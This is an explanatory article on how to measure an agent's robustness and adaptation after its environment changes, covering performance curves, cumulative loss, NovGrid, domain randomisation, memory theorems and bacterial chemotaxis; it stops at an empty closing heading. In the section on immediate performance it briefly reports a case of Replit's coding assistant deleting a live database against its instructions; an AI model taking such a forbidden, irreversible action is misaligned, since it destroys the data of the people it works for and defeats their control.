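# Robustness and adaptation time: how to judge an agent in a new environment

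## What there is to measure when an agent enters a new environment

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal. Foraging animals, warehouse robots and language models that repair software by running commands are all agents. The environment is everything that determines what the agent observes and what its actions lead to, which can include the agent's own body. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a test suite for sudden change, counts an agent's sensors and physical shape as part of the environment and leaves only its decision-making outside. By that definition, a robot with a worn wheel is in a new environment even if its surroundings are the same.

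An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Most of the measurements below come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns its policy by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that classical work in the field trained and tested agents in identical environments. A high score therefore showed only that the agent had mastered that environment. Generalisation is good performance in situations the agent did not encounter in training.

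Adaptation is a change in the agent's behaviour that comes from experience of the new environment and improves performance there. An agent built on a language model can adapt by updating its weights (the numbers that training sets) or by keeping a record of its experience in its context (the text it reads before it acts). *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared the two with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four environments, and scored each task before the model could learn from it. The best method that only kept experience in context, without changing the weights, raised mean success from 28.8% to 49.4%.

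### The performance curve

When an agent has learned its task and the environment then changes, a graph of its performance against its experience since the change usually shows an immediate drop, a climb as the agent adapts, and then a plateau.

Immediate performance is the height of the line on first contact with the new environment, before any adaptation. Adaptation time is the horizontal distance from the change to the point where the line reaches its final level or some stated threshold. Final performance is the height at which the line settles. Cumulative loss is the area between the line and the performance of the best possible agent over a stated period; learning theorists know it as regret. Let P* be the best possible score in an episode (one attempt at the task, from start to finish) and P(t) the agent's score in episode t. Then the cumulative loss over T episodes is

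L(T) = [P* − P(1)] + [P* − P(2)] + … + [P* − P(T)].

All four are harder to measure than the graph suggests. Immediate performance depends on how soon after the change the experimenter measures it and on how heavily the score is averaged. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, trained three standard learning algorithms to find a target on a grid and changed the environment after episode 250 of 400. They report the immediate effect separately from recovery time and from performance at the end of the test. On a scale from 0 to 1, success rates never fell by more than 0.02 immediately after the change, although one algorithm's rate later fell from 0.96 to 0.17. The immediate falls were small because each success rate is an average over the preceding 50 episodes, so a single failed episode can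 lower it by at most 0.02.

Language-model agents pose another difficulty because they can adapt within a single task. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in simulated applications that changed without notice. The score for the first task affected by a change includes whatever the model worked out during that task. The paper measures recovery separately, by how soon the agent's saved notes are correct again. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Luna did about equally well on the first affected task (30.3 and 30.1 out of 100), but Luna corrected its notes somewhat sooner, scoring 49.8 for recovery against GPT-5.5's 44.9.

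Measuring adaptation time requires a unit and a threshold at which the agent counts as adapted. *NovelGym* (2024), another test suite, allows time steps, actions or processor time as the unit. An agent that computes for an hour before each move will seem to adapt quickly if the unit is actions, but slowly if it is processor time. Thresholds also vary. *Tracking Drift* (2026) measures until performance returns to its level from before the change. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, a dissertation that builds on NovGrid, measures until the agent reaches 95% of maximum performance on the new task. Wibowo and colleagues set a fixed target of 0.90, even for an algorithm that had averaged only 0.73 before the change, so that algorithm had to exceed its earlier average to count as recovered. A threshold near the best possible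 score mostly tests mastery of the new task, while a low one tests something closer to generalisation, as *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes.

Measuring final performance means assuming that the agent's score has levelled off. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, warn that it can be hard to tell whether a learner has converged, and that convergence may take prohibitively long. In practice, experimenters report the score at the end of a fixed period, so an agent that is still improving then gets a lower score than it might have reached with more time.

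A different problem with cumulative loss is that nobody knows what the best possible agent would score in a complicated environment. *Tracking Drift* therefore compares each learner with its own results in a run where nothing changes, and reports that this was more practical than computing regret. The substitute is reasonable, but it favors bad agents, since an agent that did poorly before the change has little performance to lose. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had eight language models infer a hidden rule that then changed without announcement, and also ran them with a fixed rule. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, keeping the rule fixed raised the average score by 6.2 points. The weakest models gained less than one point because they had barely learned the original rule.

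*When Experience Helps or Hinders* (2026) reports the same split in robot learning. One system could lose less performance than another after a change and still take longer to finish its tasks. A different system passed nearly all its final tests, but only after a run of extra failures that those tests did not measure.

An agent's score doesn't always fall when the environment changes. Some changes open a better route, as when lava that used to end the episode becomes safe to cross. The old policy still earns its old score, but the best possible score has gone up, so the agent now loses a little in every episode in which it walks around the lava. This loss shows up only when the agent is compared with the best possible agent rather than with its own past performance. In Balloch's experiments, some learning methods never found the shortcut.

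### The measures in NovGrid

NovGrid is a suite of small grid worlds in which an agent learns a task, and then a rule of the world changes without warning. In the standard example, a yellow key opens the door to the goal at first, but later only a blue key does. Balloch and colleagues built four measures into the suite that map fairly directly onto the curve.

| NovGrid measure | What it records | Place on the curve |
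|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Score in the changed environment without adaptation, compared with a random agent's | Immediate performance |
| One-shot adaptive performance | Score after a single episode in the changed environment | Just after first contact |
| Adaptive efficiency | Interactions with the environment until performance converges | Adaptation time |
| Asymptotic adaptive performance | Converged score, above a random agent's | Final performance |

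To demonstrate the measures, Balloch and colleagues trained an agent on a 6-by-6 grid with two keys and one door, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. After 500,000 steps they switched which key worked and continued training for another 500,000. A random agent gets no reward in this task, so resilience was equal to the agent's own score right after the switch, 0.0531. After one episode of learning, the score was 0.22. Performance converged about 300,000 steps after the switch at a reward of 0.8, lower than before the switch. They judged this poor adaptation, as one would expect from an agent that can adapt only by continuing to learn as before.

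A high value for "resilience" is good under the 2022 definition but bad under the one in Balloch's dissertation, which redefines resilience as the gap between the agent's best score before the change and its unadapted score afterwards. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, uses the word more broadly for the ability to "withstand, adapt to, and recover from disruptive events", which covers the whole curve.

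None of the four measures is a cumulative loss. The dissertation partly makes up for this with a score that averages the agent's final reward on the old task and its mean reward while it adapts to the new one. This score can rank methods differently than adaptation speed does. In one test, lava that had been harmless became deadly. RE3, an exploration method that rewards the agent for varied experience, adapted fastest, in about 0.90 million steps. NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights, took 0.96 million, and plain PPO took 2.56 million. But RE3 had the lowest combined score, at 0.68, compared with 0.74 for PPO and 0.84 for NoisyNets (higher is better).

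Part of the explanation may be that Balloch's speed figures include only runs that mastered both tasks, while the combined score also includes runs that learned the first task and never recovered after the change. Leaving the failures out of average recovery time makes an agent that recovers either quickly or not at all look better than it is. The results also varied a lot from run to run, so the exact order of the three is uncertain.

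### Three agents compared

An invented example shows how far the measures can disagree. Three agents enter the same new environment, where the best possible score is 100 in every episode.

- Agent A drops to 70 and stays there.
- Agent B drops to 20 and climbs in a straight line to 95 over 50 episodes.
- Agent C drops to 40 and climbs in a straight line to 85 over 10 episodes.

A has the best immediate performance and B has the best final performance. C is the first to reach the threshold of 85, after 10 episodes. B gains 1.5 points per episode, so it needs (85 − 20) / 1.5, or about 43 episodes, and A never reaches 85. If the threshold were 70, A would be first, meeting it immediately, while only B would reach a threshold of 90.

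For cumulative loss, treat each climb as a continuous line, so that the loss is an area. A falls 30 points short in every episode and loses 30T over T episodes. C's shortfall shrinks evenly from 60 to 15 during the first 10 episodes. That is 37.5 on average and 375 in total, and afterwards C loses 15 an episode. From episode 10 onwards its loss is therefore

375 + 15(T − 10) = 225 + 15T.

B's shortfall shrinks from 80 to 5 over 50 episodes, an average of 42.5 and a total of 2,125, and afterwards B loses 5 an episode. From episode 50 onwards its loss is

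2,125 + 5(T − 50) = 1,875 + 5T.

A and C have equal losses when 225 + 15T = 30T, which gives T = 15. B and C have equal losses when 1,875 + 5T = 225 + 15T, which gives T = 165. (B's loss drops below A's after episode 75, but C's is lower than both by then.) So A has the smallest loss over any period shorter than 15 episodes, C from 15 to 165, and B over any longer period.

| Episodes | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C | Smallest loss |
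|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 725 | 375 | A |
| 15 | 450 | 1,031 | 450 | A and C |
| 50 | 1,500 | 2,125 | 975 | C |
| 165 | 4,950 | 2,700 | 2,700 | B and C |
| 300 | 9,000 | 3,375 | 4,725 | B |

Taylor and Stone describe the second crossing in general terms. Given enough time, a method that learns quickly will collect less total reward than one that learns very slowly but levels off slightly higher. They therefore think total reward suits tasks with a well-defined duration, and they recommend using several measures together because none is sufficient alone.

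### What the word "robust" leaves out

Which of the three agents counts as robust depends on the measure and, for cumulative loss, the period. Given the same facts, a buyer who needs the agent for a ten-episode job should take A, and one who will run it for years should probably take B.

The example also holds the environment fixed, which real comparisons cannot do. In the grid experiments of Wibowo and colleagues, the ranking of the algorithms depended on what had changed. They combined performance and recovery time into one score between 0 and 1. When the obstacles began to move, DQN scored 0.84 and PPO scored 0.39. When the agent's field of view shifted by one cell instead, PPO scored 0.73 and DQN scored 0.53. There were only five runs of each, and many of the smaller gaps between algorithms are within the variation from run to run, but no algorithm came first under every change. They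 conclude that a claim of robustness should name the changes tested and be limited to them. Such a claim is also incomplete without the measure used and the period covered.

People who call an agent robust usually have one part of the curve in mind. Some mean that it performs well in the new environment before it adapts at all, as A does. Others think an early drop matters little as long as the agent recovers in the end, so they would favour B. A third group measures how fast the agent learns and would tend to pick C. Some of this group count actions rather than time, a measure called action efficiency. A fourth group considers what the agent loses on the way, and above all whether it survives, since some mistakes lead to an irreversible state, from which it cannot return to good performance.

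## The view that a robust agent performs well before it adapts

Agent A, from the example above, dropped to a score of 70 in the new environment and never improved. Many engineers would still call it the most robust of the three, because only A performed tolerably from the first episode. They take robustness to mean immediate performance and consider anything an agent learns later a separate merit.

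The case for this view is strongest where a single failure can do permanent damage. An agent that wipes a company's records may never do it again, but the records are still lost. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database against its instructions. They also note that US aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a target that a system could never meet if it learned to avoid catastrophic errors by making them.

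Another reason is that a policy that stays fixed after training is easier to test. Engineers can examine and certify exactly what will be used, whereas a policy that keeps learning will differ from the one they examined after its first update. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that in high-stakes settings these checks will be expensive, and that engineers would probably have to repeat them after every update. It adds that even an agent that will go on learning has to be reasonably good on arrival, or nobody could safely use it. That last point is hard to dispute, so even people who prefer one of the other measures need some minimum of immediate performance.

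### The worst case and the average

An agent may enter any of several new environments, so the view needs a rule for combining the results. Let E be the set of environments in question and R(π, e) the score that policy π gets in environment e with no further training. The worst-case objective is to choose the policy that achieves

max over π of [ min over e in E of R(π, e) ].

The chosen policy is the one whose lowest score anywhere in the set is highest. Engineers design controllers this way in robust control, a branch of control engineering, and researchers in robust reinforcement learning adopted the idea from robust control.

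Maximising the average score can favour a different policy from maximising the worst-case score. Suppose one policy scores 95 in nine environments and 5 in a tenth, while another scores 70 in all ten. The first has the better average (86 against 70), but its worst score is far lower. For a delivery robot whose tenth environment is a busy road, most people would want the second.

A worst-case guarantee covers only the environments in E, though, so its value depends on the choice of E. The guarantee is worthless in practice if E is too small. If E is too large, the guarantee can become meaningless, because a single hopeless environment, where every policy scores zero, gives all policies the same worst case. One repair is to measure how far each score falls short of the best possible score in that environment, and to keep the largest shortfall small. A hopeless environment then doesn't affect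 the comparison, because every policy's shortfall there is zero.

### Training on many versions of the world

Roboticists have a training method that fits this view well. Real robots are slow and they break, so engineers often train policies in simulation. No simulator matches reality exactly, so they vary the simulator instead of trying to perfect it. Friction, or the delay between command and movement, may change from one training episode to the next. The engineers hope that a policy that works in all these versions will also work in reality, as if reality were one more version.

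*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, calls policies trained with domain randomisation robust in the sense that they work for a whole set of environments instead of overfitting to one. The review traces the idea back to 1995, when researchers added random noise to a robot's simulated sensors and actuators. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) describes a later case in which a policy learned in simulation to pivot objects held in a gripper, then did so on a real Baxter robot with no further training.

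Chen, Hu and Jin (2021) proved in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* that, under mild conditions, domain randomization can succeed without any real-world training data.

Ordinary domain randomisation, however, maximises average performance, so a policy trained on randomised simulations is not guaranteed to do well in the worst of them, let alone in the real world. In *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026) contrast domain randomisation with the worst-case methods of robust control, which may not scale to complicated nonlinear systems. They also studied when a standard training method is sure to find the best controller for a mix of simulated systems. Their proof requires the systems to be similar enough for one controller to do well on all of them.

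### Scoring an agent on arrival

Reinforcement learning researchers usually test immediate performance with zero-shot evaluation, in which they train the agent in one set of environments and then score it in others it has not trained in. In the standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, they train the agent for 25 million steps on 200 levels and then score it on the full range of levels.

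Researchers often report the generalisation gap too, which is the training score minus the test score. A small gap gives some assurance that the agent will do about as well in use as in training. But an agent that acts at random also has a gap of about zero, so the survey recommends the gap only as a supplement to the test score.

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, have built a similar comparison for agents based on language models. They run the agent on a set of tasks, run it again with something perturbed, and compute

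robustness = min(accuracy with perturbation / accuracy without, 1).

They do this for three perturbations and average the results. In one, the agent's tools fail with a probability of 0.2. In another, the environment presents the same information differently, for example with another date format or renamed fields. In the last, the instructions are reworded but keep their meaning. The tasks come from GAIA, 165 problems that involve browsing the web and handling files, and from 26 simulated customer-service cases in the benchmark τ-bench.

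The paper covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, so it predates the current generation. Across both benchmarks, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that twelve of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 when tools fail, but only two do when the instructions are reworded. The lowest score with reworded instructions is 0.76. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents handle tool failures better than rewording.

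Like the generalisation gap, the ratio can make a weak agent look good. In Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA*, the agent with the top robustness score, 0.98, has a normal accuracy of 37.8%. Another agent has a normal accuracy of 74.7% and a robustness score of 0.95. Hardly anyone would prefer the first agent, since the second solves nearly twice as many tasks with or without perturbations.

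The ratio also mixes immediate performance with recovery during the task. An agent that meets a failed tool, tries again and then finds another route gets full credit. The reworded instructions and changed formats are mild by design. They alter how things look but not which action is right, and a new environment can be much harder than that.

### What an agent must know to do well everywhere

An agent that does well in every environment on arrival does not need to adapt. *Self Organizing Classifiers* (Vargas, Takano and Murata, 2018) tested agents in mazes that changed every 10,000 trials. It remarks that a system with an adaptation time of zero "can be said to possess a generalized model", meaning one that fits both past and current environments without modification. The fit is essential because, strictly speaking, Agent A also has an adaptation time of zero, since it reaches its final level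 at once, and so does an agent that always acts at random.

Richens and Everitt (2024) turned a version of this intuition into a theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. A causal model describes which variables in the environment influence which others, and how strongly, in enough detail to predict the effect of changing one of them. Their agent observes part of its environment and makes one decision, which affects the payoff but not the environment. A shift is an outside change to one or more variables, such as fixing one at some value. Shifts can also occur with set probabilities.

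Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent chooses optimally under every such shift, its policy contains a complete causal model of everything that influences the payoff. This holds for almost all environments; the exceptions depend on finely tuned coincidences. If the agent's expected loss is at most δ under every shift, even the least favourable one, its policy contains an approximate model. The errors in that model grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. They also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model suffices for low losses.

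An invented case shows how the proof works. A doctor decides whether to refer patients to a specialist. A referral is worth +1 if the patient has a certain disease and −1 if not, and no referral is worth 0, so the doctor should refer patients when more than half of them are ill. Imagine shifts that make a randomly chosen fraction q of the patients ill, and suppose the doctor always decides optimally. If the decision flips at q = 0.375, then the natural rate of illness r must satisfy

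0.375 + 0.625r = 0.5,

which gives r = 0.2. Now suppose every patient has first received a drug, and the decision flips at about q = 0.444 instead. The same sum gives a rate of 0.1, so the drug halves the disease. An observer can work all this out from the doctor's decisions without seeing a single medical record. Richens and Everitt do the same for whole networks of causes, by finding the mixtures of shifts at which the best decision changes.

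This is good support for the view. If an agent performs well on arrival under a wide enough range of shifts, it can't be relying on luck or on surface patterns alone. (Whether fast adaptation is equally good evidence of a causal model is a separate question, discussed below.)

But Richens and Everitt's agent is told which shift has occurred. In their example, a doctor moves to a new ward and knows that the patients there have received a treatment. They chose this case because it is easier than facing an unknown shift, so any knowledge an agent needs here, it also needs in the harder case. An agent that does well without being told the shift would do equally well if told, since it could ignore the information, so it must also have a causal model. The theorem doesn't limit how long an agent needs to find out which shift it faces. A doctor who understands medicine perfectly but doesn't know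 that the patients have had the treatment may still get the first few cases wrong.

The theorem also leaves out tasks in which an action affects the agent's next situation, although Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended to them. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that can reach a wide enough variety of multi-step goals must have a model that predicts the effects of its actions. That result concerns a single environment whose rules never change, so it doesn't cover the time needed to recognise a new environment either.

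### A junction that looks the same in two environments

The time an agent needs to adapt matters even in the simplest environments. Suppose an agent comes to the same junction ten times in one of two environments. In the first, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives nothing, and in the second the rewards are swapped. The junction looks identical in both, and the agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

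A fixed policy that depends only on what the agent sees now must go left with the same probability p on every visit. It therefore earns an average of p a visit in the first environment and 1 − p in the second. The lower of these can't exceed 0.5, so such a policy can guarantee an average of at most 0.5 a visit, which it gets by tossing a coin every time.

An agent that remembers its first result does much better. It goes left once and keeps going left if that is rewarded. Otherwise, it goes right from then on. It scores at least 9 out of 10 in either environment.

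| Policy | Average payoff on the first visit, in the worse environment | Average total over ten visits, in the worse environment |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin on every visit | 0.5 | 5 |
| Go left first, then use what paid | 0 | 9 |
| Toss a coin first, then use what paid | 0.5 | 9.5 |

Tossing a coin on every visit performs better at first in the worse environment than going left and learning from the result, but it earns little more than half as much over ten visits. The last two rows also show that memory can't improve on 0.5 for the first visit. If a wrong turn ended in a ravine, remembering it would be of no use, and the view that only immediate performance counts would be entirely right.

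Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that something like the junction problem arises whenever an agent has trained on a limited number of environments. Even if the agent can see everything relevant, its training leaves it unsure what some of it means, so an unfamiliar environment acts like one with hidden information. They show that the best policy then generally needs memory, so that the agent can change course as evidence comes in. If the agent has no memory, its best policy generally involves some randomness.

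They demonstrated this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to name it. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess, and the game continues until it guesses right. A standard learning algorithm, DQN, learned to give one fixed answer per picture. That is ideal on the training pictures, but when the agent's first answer to a new picture was wrong, it kept repeating that answer. An agent that ruled out each wrong answer did far better on new pictures, with the same knowledge of clothing.

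When a picture has two possible labels, with probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36, an agent that crosses off failed answers makes 0.36 wrong guesses on average. An agent using the best strategy without memory, which is to pick labels at random in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities, makes 0.96. An agent that always names the likelier label keeps guessing forever in 36% of games.

Another of their examples partly supports the view that a robust agent performs well immediately. A robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can read a hand-drawn map, which works perfectly in the zoos it trained on, or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. Training favours the map, but the robot should look through the windows if it would misread more than 5% of new maps. It has to gather evidence before it commits itself,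 and it can do that on its first visit.

### A theorem about memory

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the junction argument. The agent pursues known goals in one of several environments, and the environment stays the same throughout an episode. Unlike the agent in Richens and Everitt's theorem, it isn't told which environment it is in. It acts on the contents of its memory, which include what it currently sees.

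The theorem concerns pairs of environments that share a bottleneck, a situation that any sufficiently good policy will reach within T steps with probability at least ρ. At the bottleneck, every action that is good in one environment must be bad in the other. Otherwise one action could be good enough in both, and the agent would not need to remember which environment it is in. In each environment, every good action must also be better than every bad one by at least some gap g.

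Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks the value of a reward for each step of delay. Suppose the agent's expected loss, compared with the best policy for that environment, is at most ε for every goal and in every environment. If

ε < ½ × ρ × γ^T × g,

then the contents of the agent's memory at the bottleneck must differ between the two environments, at least in their probabilities. With a bottleneck that good policies always reach by step 10, a discount factor of 0.99 and a gap of 1, the threshold is about 0.45. An agent whose memory is the same in both environments must lose at least that much in one of them.

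The reasoning is the same as at the junction. Low losses mean that the agent usually picks a good action at the bottleneck in each environment. No action is good in both, so the agent must behave differently in each. Its behaviour depends only on its goal and its memory, and the goal is the same, so the memory must differ. The theorem makes no assumption about how the memory works, so it applies whether the memory is a neural network or a notebook.

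The theorem shows that a competent agent must have found out which environment it is in by the time it matters, but not where the evidence should come from or how soon. If nothing before the first visit distinguishes the environments, no agent's memory can differ between them at that point, so no agent can keep its loss below the threshold.

Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small maze with a T-junction, secretly swapping the up and down controls in half the episodes. An agent without memory can succeed at most 50% of the time, but a memoryless network succeeded only 19% of the time because it often lingered at the junction until time ran out. An otherwise similar network whose input also included the last few steps reached 88%, and recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, reached 75% to 78%. A network whose input included whether the controls were swapped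 reached 100%.

These figures reflect the difficulty of training as well as the value of memory. The memoryless network did worse than a coin toss would have, and even a recurrent network that was told about the controls reached only 78%. In a more informative test, Yamin and colleagues tried to tell from each network's internal state whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the junction, they did no better than chance for any of the agents that hadn't been told. On later visits, they were right 97% to 100% of the time for the networks with memory, but still only half the time for the memoryless one.

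Research in robotics supports the same conclusion. *Sim-to-Real Transfer* found that policies with memory handled more variation in training than policies without it, and also performed better under real-world physics. Chen and colleagues also stress the importance of memory in their theory of why randomised training works.

### Can a fixed policy have a memory?

Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that the agent that remembers its first result at the junction also has a fixed policy. Its unchanging rule is "go left first, then keep choosing the direction that gives the reward". Engineers could write this rule down, test it in both environments and certify that it earns at least 9 out of 10. The fixed policies that fail are those without memory, and the worst-case objective allows agents to have memory.

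The survey of zero-shot generalisation takes this position. It defines a policy as a rule that can use the whole history of the episode, and allows the agent to adapt within an episode if that helps. It rules out only learning that carries over from one test episode to the next. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) uses stricter wording, describing the same setting as one where the policy must perform without "any fine-tuning or adaptation period".

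The reply preserves the worst-case objective, but it makes the zero-shot score depend on where the tester divides episodes. If all ten visits to the junction make up one episode, an agent that tosses a coin on the first visit and then uses what it learned about the reward will average 9.5 out of 10 in a zero-shot test. If each visit is a separate episode and the tester clears the agent's memory in between, the same agent averages 5. A zero-shot score for an agent with memory can therefore include a good deal of recovery, in which case it no longer measures immediate performance as the performance curve defines it.

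The agent has adapted by the definition used here, even though its underlying program is the same as before, because experience of the new environment changed its behaviour and improved its results. Vargas and colleagues also define adaptation by a change in behaviour, and neither definition mentions a network's weights. The word can be reserved for retraining, but then an agent that loses by going left, and always goes right afterwards, doesn't count as having adapted.

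An agent that adapts quickly can also be very hard to distinguish from one that doesn't need to adapt. Fujinami and colleagues give an example from control engineering, in which a controller has to keep a quantity x near zero. At each step x is multiplied by either 1.1 or −1.1, depending on which of two systems the controller is in, and the controller can then add a correction u. If it never does, the magnitude of x grows without limit in both systems.

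If the correction is a fixed multiple k of the current x, it brings x under control only when 1.1 + k, or −1.1 + k in the other system, lies between −1 and 1. That requires a k between −2.1 and −0.1 in the first system and between 0.1 and 2.1 in the second, so no value works for both. But a correction of −0.21 times the *previous* x works in both, because x keeps its sign from step to step in the first system and tends to switch sign in the second. The previous x therefore carries the information about which system it is, and the same formula pushes x toward zero in either one.

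If x starts at 1, the controller has no information to act on at first and makes no correction. Without random disturbances, the size of x then goes from 1 to 1.1, 1.0, 0.87 and 0.75. A formula with one number in it therefore produces a small performance curve, with a setback and a recovery. Most engineers would call this controller robust and reserve "adaptive" for something with a longer memory.

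Whichever word we use, memory makes certification harder, and certification was half of the case for fixed policies. Freezing the weights keeps the program the same, but with memory its behaviour depends on everything that has happened to it. If each of ten visits to a junction can end in two ways, there are 1,024 possible histories to check instead of one junction, which is manageable. But an agent based on a language model may keep pages of notes, and nobody can check every set of notes it might write. The small model described earlier improved a great deal just by keeping its experience in context, so an inspector who had approved its weights at the start would have approved something that later behaved quite differently. The survey's warning about repeating the checks after every update seems to apply to the notes as well.

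*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, therefore holds that systems which retain memory or act on the outside world need to be evaluated for both their robustness to perturbations and how well they recover. An operator who wants to keep the agent as it was certified can clear its memory before each job, but the agent at the junction would then have to toss a coin again every time.

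## The view that a robust agent is one that recovers in the end

In the invented example, Agent B's score fell to 20 in its new environment and took 50 episodes to climb to 95. On this view, B is still the most robust of the three agents because it ended up closest to the best possible score, and its adaptation time is a separate property, like its running costs.

The case for this view is strongest when an agent will be used for a long time. Over 10,000 episodes, Agent B's slow start adds only 0.19 points to its average loss per episode, while Agent A loses 30 points in every episode.

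The ability to recover also gives some protection against changes that nobody foresaw, which a worst-case guarantee doesn't cover. Engineers can often shorten the recovery time later, for example by giving the agent a faster processor, but this won't help an agent that would never recover.

### Basins of attraction

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. Mathematicians call the inside of the bowl a basin of attraction, meaning the set of starting points that lead to the same end point. A marble released beyond the rim is outside the basin and rolls somewhere else.

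In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint uses this idea to define an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger basin, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. The system includes the surroundings as well as whatever acts on them. Builders, bricks and a building site form one such system, because if someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders put it up again the next day. Flint measures robustness by how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they can be, and speed isn't part of the definition.

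Flint's simplest example is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by improving a guess in small steps. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it can still reach 1.414, though it may need more steps. Flint overstates the size of the basin by including every number the computer can store. With the step size in the essay, a guess of −1 leads to −1.414, and a guess of 100 makes the numbers grow without limit. The basin therefore has an edge, which tests using only guesses between 1 and 10 would miss.

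An obvious objection is that a marble in a bowl also qualifies, and hardly anyone would call a marble a robust agent. Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimising system, but a weak one. If someone puts a barrier across the slope, the ball stops there, while a capable robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over. On Flint's account the robot makes the system more robust, and the difference is one of degree. (The robot also adds new weaknesses, since changing a single bit of its memory could disable it or even reverse its goal.)

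This answer is enough for a definition of optimisation, but not for a view about agents. The marble always rolls in the same bowl, and its path doesn't depend on learning anything, whereas an agent in a new environment may have to discover which actions work before it can head for its goal. So a fair test of recovery should vary the rules of the environment as well as the starting point, and the tester has to specify which rules and starting points count.

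### Exact adaptation in bacteria

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is the best-studied example of recovery in which the end result does not depend on the time taken. It swims in straight runs of about a second, interrupted by brief tumbles that point it in a new direction. It is too small to compare the concentration of food at its two ends, so it compares the current concentration with that of the recent past. When the concentration of an attractant (a chemical it swims towards) is rising, it tumbles less often and keeps going the same way, a behaviour called chemotaxis.

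If the concentration of attractant jumps and then stays constant, a bacterium almost stops tumbling at first, but over some minutes it goes back to tumbling as often as before. This return to the old frequency is called exact adaptation. Without it, the bacterium's sensors would stay saturated in rich surroundings, and it could not detect any further rise.

Biologists knew roughly how this works. Receptors on the cell are either active or inactive, and active ones cause tumbling. Attractant makes the receptors less active. An enzyme called CheR attaches methyl groups, small chemical tags that make the receptors more active again, and another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags. But in earlier models, the tags exactly offset the attractant's effect only if the quantities in the cell had precisely the right values.

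The physicists Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that needs no such tuning. They assumed that CheB removes tags only from active receptors, while CheR adds them at a constant rate R. When attractant silences the receptors, CheB has little to work on and the tags build up until the two rates balance again. In the simplest version, that happens when the activity A satisfies

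A = K × R / (B − R),

where B is CheB's maximum rate and K is a constant that describes how CheB responds to activity. The concentration of attractant doesn't appear in the formula, so the final activity is the same at any concentration.

Barkai and Leibler checked a fuller model by simulating 6,157 altered versions of a reference cell. When they randomly raised or lowered every parameter by a factor of two, more than 80% of the resulting cells still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. The adaptation time, about 10 minutes in the reference cell, varied widely. They concluded that robustness belongs to particular properties of a network and not to the network as a whole.

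Uri Alon and colleagues, including Barkai and Leibler, tested the prediction in living cells in 1999. They deleted the gene for CheR and added back a copy controlled by a chemical switch, so they could set how much CheR the cells made. Then they added a large dose of an attractant and filmed the cells to count their tumbles. They defined the adaptation time as how long the tumbling frequency took to get halfway back to its steady level. They defined precision as the steady tumbling frequency of untreated cells divided by that of treated cells, so 1 means perfect adaptation. The Biocircuits teaching chapter *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* gives approximate values read from the published graphs.

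| CheR, relative to normal | Adaptation time (minutes) | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 22.0 | 1.13 |
| 0.79 | 13.0 | 1.16 |
| 1.20 | 9.0 | 0.82 |
| 2.23 | 4.9 | 0.83 |
| 3.26 | 3.0 | 0.99 |
| 4.50 | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| 5.74 | 1.0 | 0.98 |

The adaptation time changed more than twentyfold, while precision stayed within about 20% of 1, a deviation Alon and colleagues attributed to experimental error. They got similar results when they changed the amounts of other proteins. With about 12 times the normal amount of CheB, for instance, adaptation took 15 minutes instead of 10 but was still exact within error. Cells with no CheR could not adapt, so this robustness has a limit too.

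The steady tumbling frequency also rose about threefold across the range in the table, so each cell returned to its own earlier frequency rather than a common one. Because exact adaptation only restores a cell's earlier behavior, a cell that navigated badly before the change could in principle recover perfectly and still navigate badly. In practice, Alon and colleagues report that returning to the earlier frequency seems to matter more than what that frequency is. Mutants that adapt only partially are poor at finding attractants even if they tumble at nearly the normal frequency, while mutants that adapt fully but tumble at an unusual frequency do about as well as normal cells.

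### Why the speed can vary while the end result stays the same

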